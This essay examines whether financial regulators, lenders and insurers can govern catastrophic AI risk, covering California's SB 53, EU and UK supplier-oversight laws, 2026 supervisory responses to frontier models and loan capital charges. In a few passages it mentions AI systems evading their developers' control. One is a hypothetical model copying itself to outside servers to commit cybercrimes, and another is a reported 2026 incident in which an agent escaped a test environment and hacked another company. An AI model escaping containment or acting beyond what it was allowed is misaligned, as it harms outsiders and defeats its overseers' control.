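# Legitimacy limits on governing AI risk through financial regulators, lenders and insurers

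## How financial institutions come to govern other industries

Governments usually deal with a dangerous industry by passing a safety law and having an agency enforce it, but they can also work through finance. Almost every large company needs a bank, borrows money and buys insurance, and the firms that provide these services can turn a company away, charge it more or attach conditions. Researchers in law and economics have asked whether that pressure could make frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, more careful about the worst harms their products might cause.

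### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, or damage on a scale its developer could not pay for. A statute needs a sharper line, and California drew one in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

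- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

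Legislators chose these numbers and changed them along the way. In an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill, the threshold was more than 100 people. The largest technology companies could pay a billion dollars, so that figure does not mark the point where a developer's money runs out. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the Act did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, considered this a mistake.

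California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that passes the catastrophic threshold. They think California was right to put transparency ahead of liability, but the cap makes the penalty under the Act itself tiny relative to the harm a catastrophe would do.

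### Why outsiders would bear most of the harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. If one firm's AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down another firm's core software, the victim is a customer. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits a series of cybercrimes, the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

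The difference matters because customers can punish a careless company. They can pay less for a product they think is unsafe or stop buying it, and the company's reputation suffers with other buyers. Third parties can't do this because they buy nothing from the company. An engineered disease would kill some of the developer's customers too, but no choice they made as buyers would have protected them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that firms keep the private gains from frontier development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release and scale.

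Shareholders do not bear the full harm either, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $50 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $500 billion of damage to third parties. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $50 million. A safety measure that removed the risk for $200 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. Ordinary lawsuits cannot close that gap, however much the courts award, because the company could not pay.

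### Three channels

Prudential supervision, the official oversight meant to keep banks and insurers solvent and the financial system stable, can also affect their suppliers. Suppose a bank runs its fraud checks on an AI developer's model. The supervisor asks the bank how it would cope if the model failed or leaked customers' data. To satisfy the supervisor, the bank asks the developer for test results, prompt notice of incidents and a right to audit. The developer agrees or risks losing the account. In this arrangement the supervisor never deals with the developer and is concerned only with the bank's possible losses. Some laws go further and let financial regulators directly oversee critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure would endanger the financial firms that rely on them.

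When a developer borrows to build data centres, the lender writes credit conditions into the loan agreement. These are the price and terms of the loan and the promises the borrower makes, such as keeping insurance in force or reporting safety incidents. If the borrower breaks a promise, the lender can charge more, stop advancing funds or demand repayment. Officials can influence these conditions indirectly through the capital requirement, the share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that the bank must fund with shareholders' money. A higher requirement for loans to one industry makes those loans more expensive for the bank, which will try to pass the cost on to borrowers.

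An insurer decides whether to cover a developer's liability, at what price and on what conditions. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning the policyholder has less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. Trout lists the usual remedies: leaving part of every loss with the policyholder, setting the premium by that policyholder's own risk, monitoring its conduct, insisting on safety standards and refusing claims when it breaks the terms. If these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, the result is regulation by insurance. A company without the assets to pay the damages it could owe has little reason to buy such cover, so a legislature may have to make it compulsory.

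In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) group insurance with auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. They argue that such mechanisms are self-enforcing because they steer capital, but they do not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

### Why governments use intermediaries

Textbook regulation has two parties, a regulator and a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third, the intermediary, which supplies expertise, helps put rules into practice and monitors the target. Banks and insurers are unusual intermediaries because they have their own money at risk.

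Governing through insurers is attractive mainly because they already collect information about the firms they cover. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) explains that an insurer studies a customer when it decides whether to sell a policy, and again when it decides whether to pay a claim. An agency would have to spend public money to collect the same facts. Logue also argues that industries capture their regulators most easily when the firms are few, rich and alike in their interests while the people whom regulation protects are scattered, which is a fair description of frontier AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a commercial reason to resist capture.

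Financial institutions also have leverage over people who need their services. Most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage, Logue notes, and cannot get the mortgage without home insurance, so a private company decides who may own a house and what condition it must be in. Financial institutions can also act faster than legislatures. An insurer can change its terms at the next renewal, whereas California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, a year before signing another, SB 53.

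American fire insurance is the standard example. *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015) recounts that lenders required businesses to insure their buildings, which gave insurers leverage that they made little use of at first. As late as 1904, their rates typically gave no reward for fire-resistant construction, because insurers that could raise premiums in step with losses were not much concerned about high losses. In February of that year a fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore, and in 1906 an earthquake and fire wrecked San Francisco. Further rate rises met political resistance and competition from groups of manufacturers that insured one another, and insurers began to see prevention as the cheaper option.

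The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade association, issued a model building code in 1905 and sent experts to inspect cities. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that the Board's committee examined 55 large cities at a cost to members of $183,635. Within 18 months of the first report, 43 of the inspected cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences, seeking both safety and lower premiums.

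Insurers still work this way. Their industry grades each community on its building codes and how well officials enforce them, on a scale from 1 (exemplary enforcement) to 10, according to *How Does the BCEGS Work?*, MTAS's guide for Tennessee towns. Individual insurers may use the grade to set prices. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that the published grades push local governments to tighten codes that builders and cost-conscious homeowners would rather leave loose.

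How much insurers contributed to the fall in city fires is unclear, since Rhodes also lists the spread of electricity, better firefighting and other technical improvements. The comparison with AI is also limited because fires were common enough to give insurers losses to learn from. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to struggle with AI catastrophes because no comparable record exists.

### Legality, effectiveness and legitimacy

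Whether a government may lawfully use a bank or an insurer in this way depends on the public body's mandate, meaning the objectives and powers the law gives it. Judging whether the method works requires evidence about whether developers take more care and whether harm falls. Showing that the method is lawful and effective does not settle whether it is legitimate, which depends on rightful authority to make binding decisions for others.

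Local boards of fire insurers fixed prices together, a practice that 19 states had outlawed by 1906, according to the historian Baranoff. Where the law forbade open collusion, insurers set up private bureaus that issued "advisory" rates, which complied with the letter of the law. Collective pricing did work, at least for people with claims. Policyholders recovered about 40% of what insurers owed them after the Chicago fire of 1871, and about 90% after the Baltimore fire. But a private group set the prices, and customers had no way to contest them. Several states responded by bringing the group under public control. In 1909 Kansas required insurers to submit their rates to the state insurance department, which could overrule them, and New York passed a lighter law in 1911. By 1920 more than 20 states had accepted the insurers' associations in exchange for oversight.

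The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two grounds on which people might accept such authority. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected, or of representatives they elected, in the decision. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve problems people want solved. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation with interested groups.

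Bank supervisors have little input legitimacy, since voters do not choose them. They rely instead on results and on procedure, which includes consulting on draft rules, giving reasons, and answering to courts and legislative committees. A private insurer or lender has a weaker claim to legitimacy because it answers to its shareholders, negotiates in confidence, and has no duty to hear the third parties who would suffer most in an AI catastrophe. A model building code avoided some of this problem because it bound nobody until a city adopted it, and many cities changed it first.

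Good results also do little to establish insurers' authority when the aim is to prevent something very rare. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, the insurers' conditions may have worked, or there may have been little danger, and the public has no easy way to tell. Their legitimacy therefore depends more on participation and fair process. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) supports participation for a different reason, arguing that democratic governments ought to have a say in frontier AI because it is likely to transform society.

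### Why legislatures delegate

Elected legislatures delegate large decisions to unelected bodies that they do not direct day to day. Early insurance laws show one reason why. In 1851 New York required insurers to hold at least $100,000 in capital, and other states copied the figure. Baranoff observes that this minimum did little for policyholders when a large fire caused losses above it. A number fixed in statute does not adjust as risks change, and legislators lack the time and training to keep revising it. By about 1880, some 25 states had insurance departments.

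In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in regulating AI, where making rules early may entrench mistakes and waiting may leave society exposed. Uncertainty about AI's risks therefore strengthens the case for a standing body with some discretion, which can start modestly and adjust as evidence comes in.

Independence from politicians also makes promises believable. A government facing an election benefits from cheap credit now, while the inflation comes later. A minister may want to spare a failing bank that has powerful friends. By putting such decisions out of its own reach, a legislature gives savers and investors a reason to trust that money will stay stable and banks sound. Legislators also commonly delegate to avoid blame for unpopular choices, which is a worse reason.

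Legislatures vary in how much authority they delegate, and California's SB 53 delegates little. The legislature kept the final decision on who the law covers and what counts as a catastrophe. The Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier developer each year, but it can only recommend changes, and its review does not include the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds for a catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services has slightly more power, because it may decide by regulation that a federal reporting regime is strict enough to substitute for California's.

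A financial supervisor that began setting conditions for AI developers would be using powers that legislators had granted for keeping banks and insurers sound, much as some supervisors did when they took up climate change. Critics would call this mandate creep, a body's gradual move into aims its law did not clearly give it. The supervisor could answer that a catastrophe would ruin banks too, but protecting financial firms from losses does not give it authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

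## Prudential supervision and its reach to AI developers

A supervisor may only make demands that serve the objectives in its statute. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It must promote the safety and soundness of the firms it authorises, mainly by keeping their conduct or failure from damaging the stability of the financial system. It must also help to protect insurance policyholders. The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised banks since 2014, with the aim of keeping them sound and the financial system stable. American agencies can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. None of these bodies has the physical safety of the public as an objective.

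Supervisors use a test called financial materiality, under which a risk counts only if it could cause losses to financial firms or disrupt the financial system. To apply the test to an AI model, a supervisor has to identify how the model could harm a bank or insurer. A bank may rely on the model and lose money when it fails, or criminals may use the model to attack the bank. A bank may also have lent money to the developer, or to businesses that a disaster would ruin, and an insurer may have to pay claims. The supervisor then assesses how likely the loss is and how large it would be relative to the firm's capital. The test excludes harm that would not affect a financial firm, such as the death of someone with no debts and no insurance.

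### Demands on banks and insurers

Supervisors begin by inspecting banks. Each large euro-area bank has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff, who can read its contracts, interview its managers and set deadlines for fixing problems. An inspector examining the bank's use of AI could ask how it tested a model, who checks the model's output and how long the bank could operate without it.

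In its 2024 cyber-resilience stress test, the ECB had banks assume that an attacker had already broken in and damaged the databases of their core systems, and then show how they would recover. In July 2026, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board told bank chief executives in a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, to fix without delay any weaknesses still open from that test (Buch, 2026).

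Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through a disruption. The European Union's version, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. Of the prudential tools, these rules come closest to reaching AI developers because they govern banks' contracts with technology suppliers, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* points out. When a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the supplier.

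If a supervisor finds a bank's controls weak, it can impose a capital add-on, which requires that bank to hold extra shareholders' money. The add-on gives the bank a reason to improve its controls or stop using a troublesome supplier. An AI developer that supplies the bank pays nothing, and notices only if the bank changes its behaviour as a customer.

All of these tools draw on the same specialist staff inside a bank. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a bank lobby group, asked the ECB to delay inspections and DORA's penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a bank's live systems, so that cyber teams could concentrate on the threat from frontier AI. Buch's letter moved the deadline for an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and left changes to inspections to be decided case by case.

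The pressure that reaches a developer this way concerns the service it sells to banks. Buch asked banks to find out whether their technology suppliers were ready for faster disclosure and repair of software flaws. A bank can reasonably ask an AI company about that, as well as about outages and the handling of customer data. It would struggle to justify asking for the results of tests on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

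Banks also have less bargaining power than this arrangement assumes. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said in May 2026 that euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that large American banks had early access and were rushing to fix the weaknesses it had exposed. A developer that can choose which banks get its best model has little reason to fear losing any one of them as a customer.

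### Direct oversight of suppliers

Laws on critical third parties let financial authorities deal directly with suppliers. Britain, the European Union and the United States each have such laws, but they differ in design.

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier to financial firms if it believes that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, can recommend suppliers to designate. They also write and enforce the rules for designated suppliers, which took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must assess its own compliance every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. Regulators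 can demand information, commission an expert review, issue directions and, as a last resort, restrict the services the supplier provides to financial firms.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide whether a technology supplier is critical to the financial sector. They consider how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. One of the three then becomes the supplier's lead overseer, with power to request documents, investigate and inspect premises. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

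The overseer's conclusions about the supplier's actual practices have less force because they are recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If it refuses, national supervisors can ultimately order banks to suspend or stop using the service, so the final sanction falls on the supplier's customers.

The American Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The agencies do not have to designate the company first, but the bank must notify its agency of the arrangement within 30 days. The covered services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions, so a model that processes loan files would probably qualify, while one that helps staff draft emails might not. The agencies do not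 publish the names of the suppliers they examine. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, has had no equivalent power since a temporary one lapsed at the end of 2001.

The European authorities' first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Google also builds frontier models, and banks can use other developers' models through the big cloud companies, so an overseer may already have a partial view of AI services. But the overseer's authority comes from the cloud company's role in finance and does not extend to Google's decisions about which models to train.

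In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no companies in the British regime's first year, and urged the government to bring in the AI and cloud companies on which finance depends. Supervisors' later statements give no sign that an AI specialist had joined the British or European list. In June the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, named dependence on a few AI providers as a weakness but did not propose designating any of them. Its *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) refers instead to the EU's AI Act, a separate law that already places stricter duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Probably, then, no authority had designated a specialist frontier developer under either regime by December 2026.

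Designation would help with some dangers. An overseer could examine how well a developer protects its systems from intruders, and better protection would make the model harder to steal, whether the thief wanted it for bank fraud or for biological weapons. This benefit beyond finance is the best argument for using supplier oversight against catastrophic risk. The ESRB, a financial authority, already expects malicious actors to obtain models of this strength eventually, through leaks, theft, open release or their own development.

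Still, the regimes are based on services provided to financial firms, and a model in development is not yet part of any service. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. A financial overseer of OpenAI could have asked afterwards whether the escape exposed weaknesses in the services that banks were buying, but it would have had no clear basis for approving or stopping the test.

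### The supervisory response in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted financial authorities to act in the spring of 2026. In April, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued a bulletin that named the model and described its ability to find and combine software flaws "at machine speed". The bulletin drew on the office's existing guidelines for cyber risk, operational resilience and suppliers, all addressed to financial institutions. The same month, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos.

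In a joint statement on 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA judged that current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and more cheaply, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). They expected financial firms to keep track of outside software, control access to their networks, prepare to repair flaws in large numbers and recover quickly, as set out in the FCA's *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*.

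The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. According to CMS's *ESRB*, it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB's concern is speed. Software companies commonly have 90 days to fix a newly found flaw before its finder makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB thinks frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. Banks test each fix before installing it, because a bad one can cause an outage. If critical fixes arrive faster than banks can test them, banks must either leave the flaws open or install code they have not properly checked.

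The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defenders too, but only over several years, with attackers ahead until then. It asked for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new frontier models, because unequal access would leave some institutions weaker than others. Supervisors who want more banks to use the strongest models have a reason to favour wider release, at least to defenders, while someone worried about engineered diseases might prefer that fewer people had such models.

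Also on 7 July, Buch sent her letter to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly (the number is from Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). Every bank had until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, named responsibilities, resources and a timetable. In the short term, the plans had to cover faster repair of flaws, better detection of intruders and a check on suppliers. Longer-term work included replacing old systems and rehearsing recovery. Supervisory teams were to discuss each plan with the bank and follow its progress, while the ECB compared all the plans and reported back on common weaknesses.

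Buch based the request on DORA and wrote that responsibility lay primarily with the banks' own management. AI developers received no instructions. On 31 July, the three European Supervisory Authorities then called for consistent supervision of the technology risks from frontier models. Their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) describes their role as coordinating the national authorities. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, started to assess how heavily banks and insurers rely on the same technology platforms, according to Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*.

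Supervisors had moved quickly, using powers they already held. A bank can lower its exposure to AI-assisted attacks by repairing its systems, whatever the developer does. The ECB also had a legal basis, a deadline and staff to follow up. Few AI safety agencies, if any, seem to have comparable reach into an industry.

### Bailey's letters to the G20

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates international standard-setters and financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB makes recommendations and monitors whether members follow them. Its charter creates no legal obligations, so the FSB could not license or block an AI model.

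In his letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, dated 28 August 2026 and published three days later, he went further than the supervisors had. He wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models, and that this raised risks "for the financial sector and beyond" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He called support for safe and responsible release a priority for both financial stability and economic growth.

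In the Financial Stability Board (2026) press release, Bailey addresses governments when he "calls on jurisdictions" to take appropriate steps on model release and deployment, while the FSB considers what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". Financial firms are to strengthen their defences, make sure they can rebuild critical systems from bare machines after an attack, and attend to the resilience of shared technology suppliers. Bailey claims no power over model release for the FSB, the Bank of England or any other financial regulator.

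Some coverage missed this distinction. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* read the letter as, in effect, a call for financial regulators to push safety controls back to developers before release. The FSB may have contributed to the confusion, because its press release and its summary of the letter (Bailey, 2026) also ask "authorities" to act on model release, and in an FSB document that word usually means financial authorities. But G20 finance ministers belong to governments that can propose AI legislation, and the press release uses "jurisdictions" where it describes the request in full.

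In making the request, Bailey told ministers about a gap in the law and left the decision to them, and they can ignore his advice. A critic could fairly object that advice from the head of a central bank carries unusual weight, and that a financial official lacks expertise "beyond" the financial sector. The objection would be much stronger if Bailey had tried to close the gap himself.

The ministers did largely ignore it. The G20 (2026) chair's statement, issued after their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, welcomed investment in AI, recognised the importance of addressing risks, including those to finance, and looked forward to the FSB's paper on responsible adoption. It contained no promise on the release of models. The rest covered economic growth, global imbalances, financial literacy, sovereign debt and modernising financial regulation.

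Bailey wrote again on 12 October, before the ministers' next meeting in Bangkok. The FSB's announcement, reprinted by Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, mentions AI risks and a call for continued vigilance, but it does not repeat any request about model release. The main AI item was the final version of the FSB's sound practices, which the list of the FSB's *Reports to the G20* describes as 12 practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. The announcement adds that safe adoption across the financial system will remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027. Over six weeks, the emphasis had moved from how developers release models to how banks use them, which is the part that financial authorities control.

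Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, in the August letter, Bailey also worried about high valuations of AI-related investments and about the growing web of investments between AI companies and large cloud providers, which could spread a shock. These concerns could conflict with the one about dangerous models, because halting the release of a major model might cause the fall in share prices that a stability authority fears. Nothing in the letter suggests that Bailey would put share prices first, but a financial stability authority, unlike a safety agency, would have to weigh them.

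### The financial materiality gap

Suppose an AI model helps someone release an engineered disease that kills 40,000 people. American agencies value preventing one death at about $12.5 million when they assess safety rules, so the harm comes to about $500 billion. If half of the dead had life insurance paying $200,000 each, insurers would lose $4 billion, and banks might lose another $1 billion on loans to businesses the outbreak ruins. Losses on supervised balance sheets would then total $5 billion, so 1% of the harm would count under the materiality test.

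American banks alone earned about $268 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, so a $5 billion loss equals roughly one week of their earnings. Insurers and banks would cover such a loss out of earnings, and a supervisor that had concentrated on other things would still have met its statutory duty.

The gap matters most when someone has to pay for prevention. In the earlier example, the developer's owners would not pay $200 million a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of $500 billion of harm, because their own expected loss was only $50 million. The expected loss to banks and insurers is $5 million, so on these figures a supervisor following its objective strictly would have even less reason than the owners to require the spending. Losses to banks and insurers would justify the $200 million on their own only if they reached $200 billion, or 40% of the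 damage.

Britain's *National Risk Register* for 2026 describes a cyberattack that overwrites the data on financial institutions' hard drives, as Martin (2026) recounts in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who doubted their account balances could withdraw their money in large numbers. If such an attack did $50 billion of damage and $45 billion of it fell on supervised firms, a supervisor would count 90% of the harm. The supervisor would therefore give the attack nine times as much weight as the epidemic, although it does a tenth of the harm.

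The ESRB's 2026 warning defines frontier AI models as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect offensive or defensive cyber operations. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside this definition. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them and lists biological weapons among the dangers. The ESRB's definition is sensible for its purpose, but its warning is not an assessment of AI risk in general.

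### Whether a large enough catastrophe always counts

Supporters of a wider role for supervisors can reasonably reply that the 1% figure holds only while the rest of the economy keeps working. In a very large disaster, people stop travelling and working, many borrowers default together and investors sell everything at once, so financial losses grow much faster than the direct damage. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, even the market for American government bonds seized up, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them within two months. An AI catastrophe on that scale would threaten every bank, so a supervisor who ignored the risk because the first losses would fall elsewhere would be failing to do the job the statute sets out.

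The largest catastrophes could cause a banking crisis, but Covid shows how much harm can occur without one. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet American banks made a record profit of about $279 billion in 2021. Governments and central banks had spent enormous sums to support households and companies, so the banks' survival does not prove that the danger was small. But a supervisor can expect such rescues in a disaster, and they keep losses off the balance sheets it watches. Many catastrophes would also be far smaller than Covid. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an event that killed 50,000 people could still leave the banks sound.

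Supervisors' claim to authority over AI risk is weaker still when the risk is improbable. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a standard that doesn't cover a one-in-a-thousand event, however severe. Supervisors do consider rarer events in stress tests, but they usually ask for scenarios that are both severe and plausible, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to show that a given scenario is plausible.

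If a supervisor became convinced that an AI-enabled pandemic was likely and large enough to bring down banks, its objective would give it reason to act. It could ask banks for more capital, spare staff, remote working and plans for mass default. These measures would help the financial system survive the pandemic but would not reduce the number of deaths. Lowering the chance of a pandemic would require changing what the developer does, and Bailey turned to governments for that.

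A bank supervisor that claimed authority over AI developers because their models could harm banks would also need to explain where that authority stopped. War can ruin banks too, and the ECB planned a stress test for 2026 on banks' exposure to geopolitical shocks, but this gives it no authority over foreign policy. Natural pandemics threaten banks as much as engineered ones do, but this gives bank supervisors no authority over hospitals or laboratories. Supporters could limit the authority to activities that banks finance or depend on. This limit is workable. It would cover a developer that sold models to many banks or borrowed heavily from them, and exclude one that did neither, however dangerous its models were.

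At the end of her letter's annex on cyber defence, Buch suggested that banks could consider whether their wider risk appetite, including their policies on granting loans, still fits the changing threat. She did not mention loans to AI companies. A bank that followed the suggestion would start with borrowers that hackers might cripple, but the same review could cover the companies whose models make the hacking easier.

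## Credit conditions and capital charges on lending to AI companies

Banks could attach safety terms to their loans to AI companies, and regulators could make those loans more expensive by raising the capital banks must hold against them. Both methods depend on developers needing bank credit, but in 2026 most of their money comes from other sources.

### Safety terms in loan agreements

The promises in a loan agreement are called covenants. Most concern money, such as a limit on debt relative to profits, but lenders also require borrowers to obey environmental law and allow inspections. A lender to a frontier AI developer could also require a yearly security audit by an outside firm, notice of serious incidents within a few days, and compliance with the safety framework that the developer publishes under SB 53.

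Lenders rarely demand immediate repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant. They usually waive the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter terms, and the borrower accepts because a default could lead its other lenders to demand repayment too.

Loan covenants can change how companies behave. The economists Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi studied the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10% to 20% reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. Afterwards the companies cut acquisitions and capital spending, and their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs. Lenders had this influence well before a company missed a payment.

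A lender could also impose a larger penalty than SB 53's $1 million maximum. Raising the interest rate on a $15 billion loan by a quarter of a percentage point would cost the borrower $37.5 million a year.

Lenders have little reason of their own to use this power for public safety. A bank that has lent $1 billion to the developer in the earlier example can lose no more than that. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, its expected loss is at most $1 million a year. The bank could cover that by adding 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, which is much easier than learning to judge whether an AI model is safe. If it did ask about safety, it might lose the business to a rival that didn't.

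Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting developers that reduce risk to attract capital on better terms and competitors to copy them. Their formula values an investment at its expected return minus a penalty for how widely that return could vary, and the penalty grows with the investor's dislike of risk. But they acknowledge that the expected return is private, so it leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. One of their cases is BP, whose 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost it $65 billion and 55% of its market value. They credit investors with pushing BP towards fuller disclosure and better safety procedures. That pressure came after the spill, and investors' wishes can change. In February 2025, facing complaints about its returns, BP cut planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

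Lenders may even prefer a developer that moves faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's share prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the core of its business plan. Anthropic claimed it would lose to rivals without self-improving AI. A credit officer who believed this would see a long pause for safety as a threat to repayment.

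### The cost of a higher risk weight

Bank regulators calculate the capital for a loan with a short formula:

capital = exposure × risk weight × required ratio

The exposure is the amount the bank has lent. The risk weight is a percentage that rises with the chance of losing money on the loan. The required ratio in this example is 10.5%, the international minimum of 8% plus a standard buffer of 2.5%. Banks may meet part of the minimum with certain long-term debt, but the example assumes they meet it entirely with shareholders' money, which somewhat overstates the effect.

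A bank needs $105 million of capital for a $1 billion loan with a risk weight of 100%. At 150% it needs $157.5 million, or $52.5 million more. Shareholders expect a higher return than the bank's own lenders do, and if the difference is 5 percentage points, the extra capital costs the bank $2.625 million a year, or about 0.26 percentage points on the loan. The table also includes a borrower with a very strong credit rating, whose risk weight is only 20% in countries that let banks use ratings for this purpose.

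| $1 billion loan | Risk weight | Capital at 10.5% | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 100% | $105 million | |
| Same company with surcharge | 150% | $157.5 million | $2.625 million (0.26 points) |
| Company rated AA- or better | 20% | $21 million | |
| Same company with surcharge | 30% | $31.5 million | $0.525 million (0.05 points) |

The surcharge would have little effect on the largest cloud companies. Most of them were rated AA- or better, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026).

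The surcharge would also have little effect on a less creditworthy developer. In the earlier example, the safety measure that removed the risk cost $200 million a year. If regulators dropped the surcharge for any developer that adopted the measure, then at 0.26 points a developer would have to owe banks about $76 billion before the saving covered that cost.

Without such an exemption, careful and careless developers would pay the same surcharge, so it would discourage borrowing without encouraging care. Regulators who wanted to reward care would have to grade developers by how dangerous their work is.

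Regulators can set much higher risk weights. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, chose 1,250% for many crypto assets. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, that requires a dollar of capital for every dollar of exposure. The same weight on loans to AI developers would probably end bank lending to them, and an authority whose job is to keep banks solvent would in effect have banned it.

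A risk weight is meant only to match a bank's capital to its chance of losses. Regulators would be justified in raising the weight on loans to AI companies if they thought banks were underestimating the damage from a collapse in the AI boom. But that charge would depend on a borrower's debts and revenue, so a developer that released a dangerous model early and earned more from it might qualify for a lower weight. Prudential law does not clearly provide for a charge based on danger to the public, because most of that harm never reaches a bank's balance sheet.

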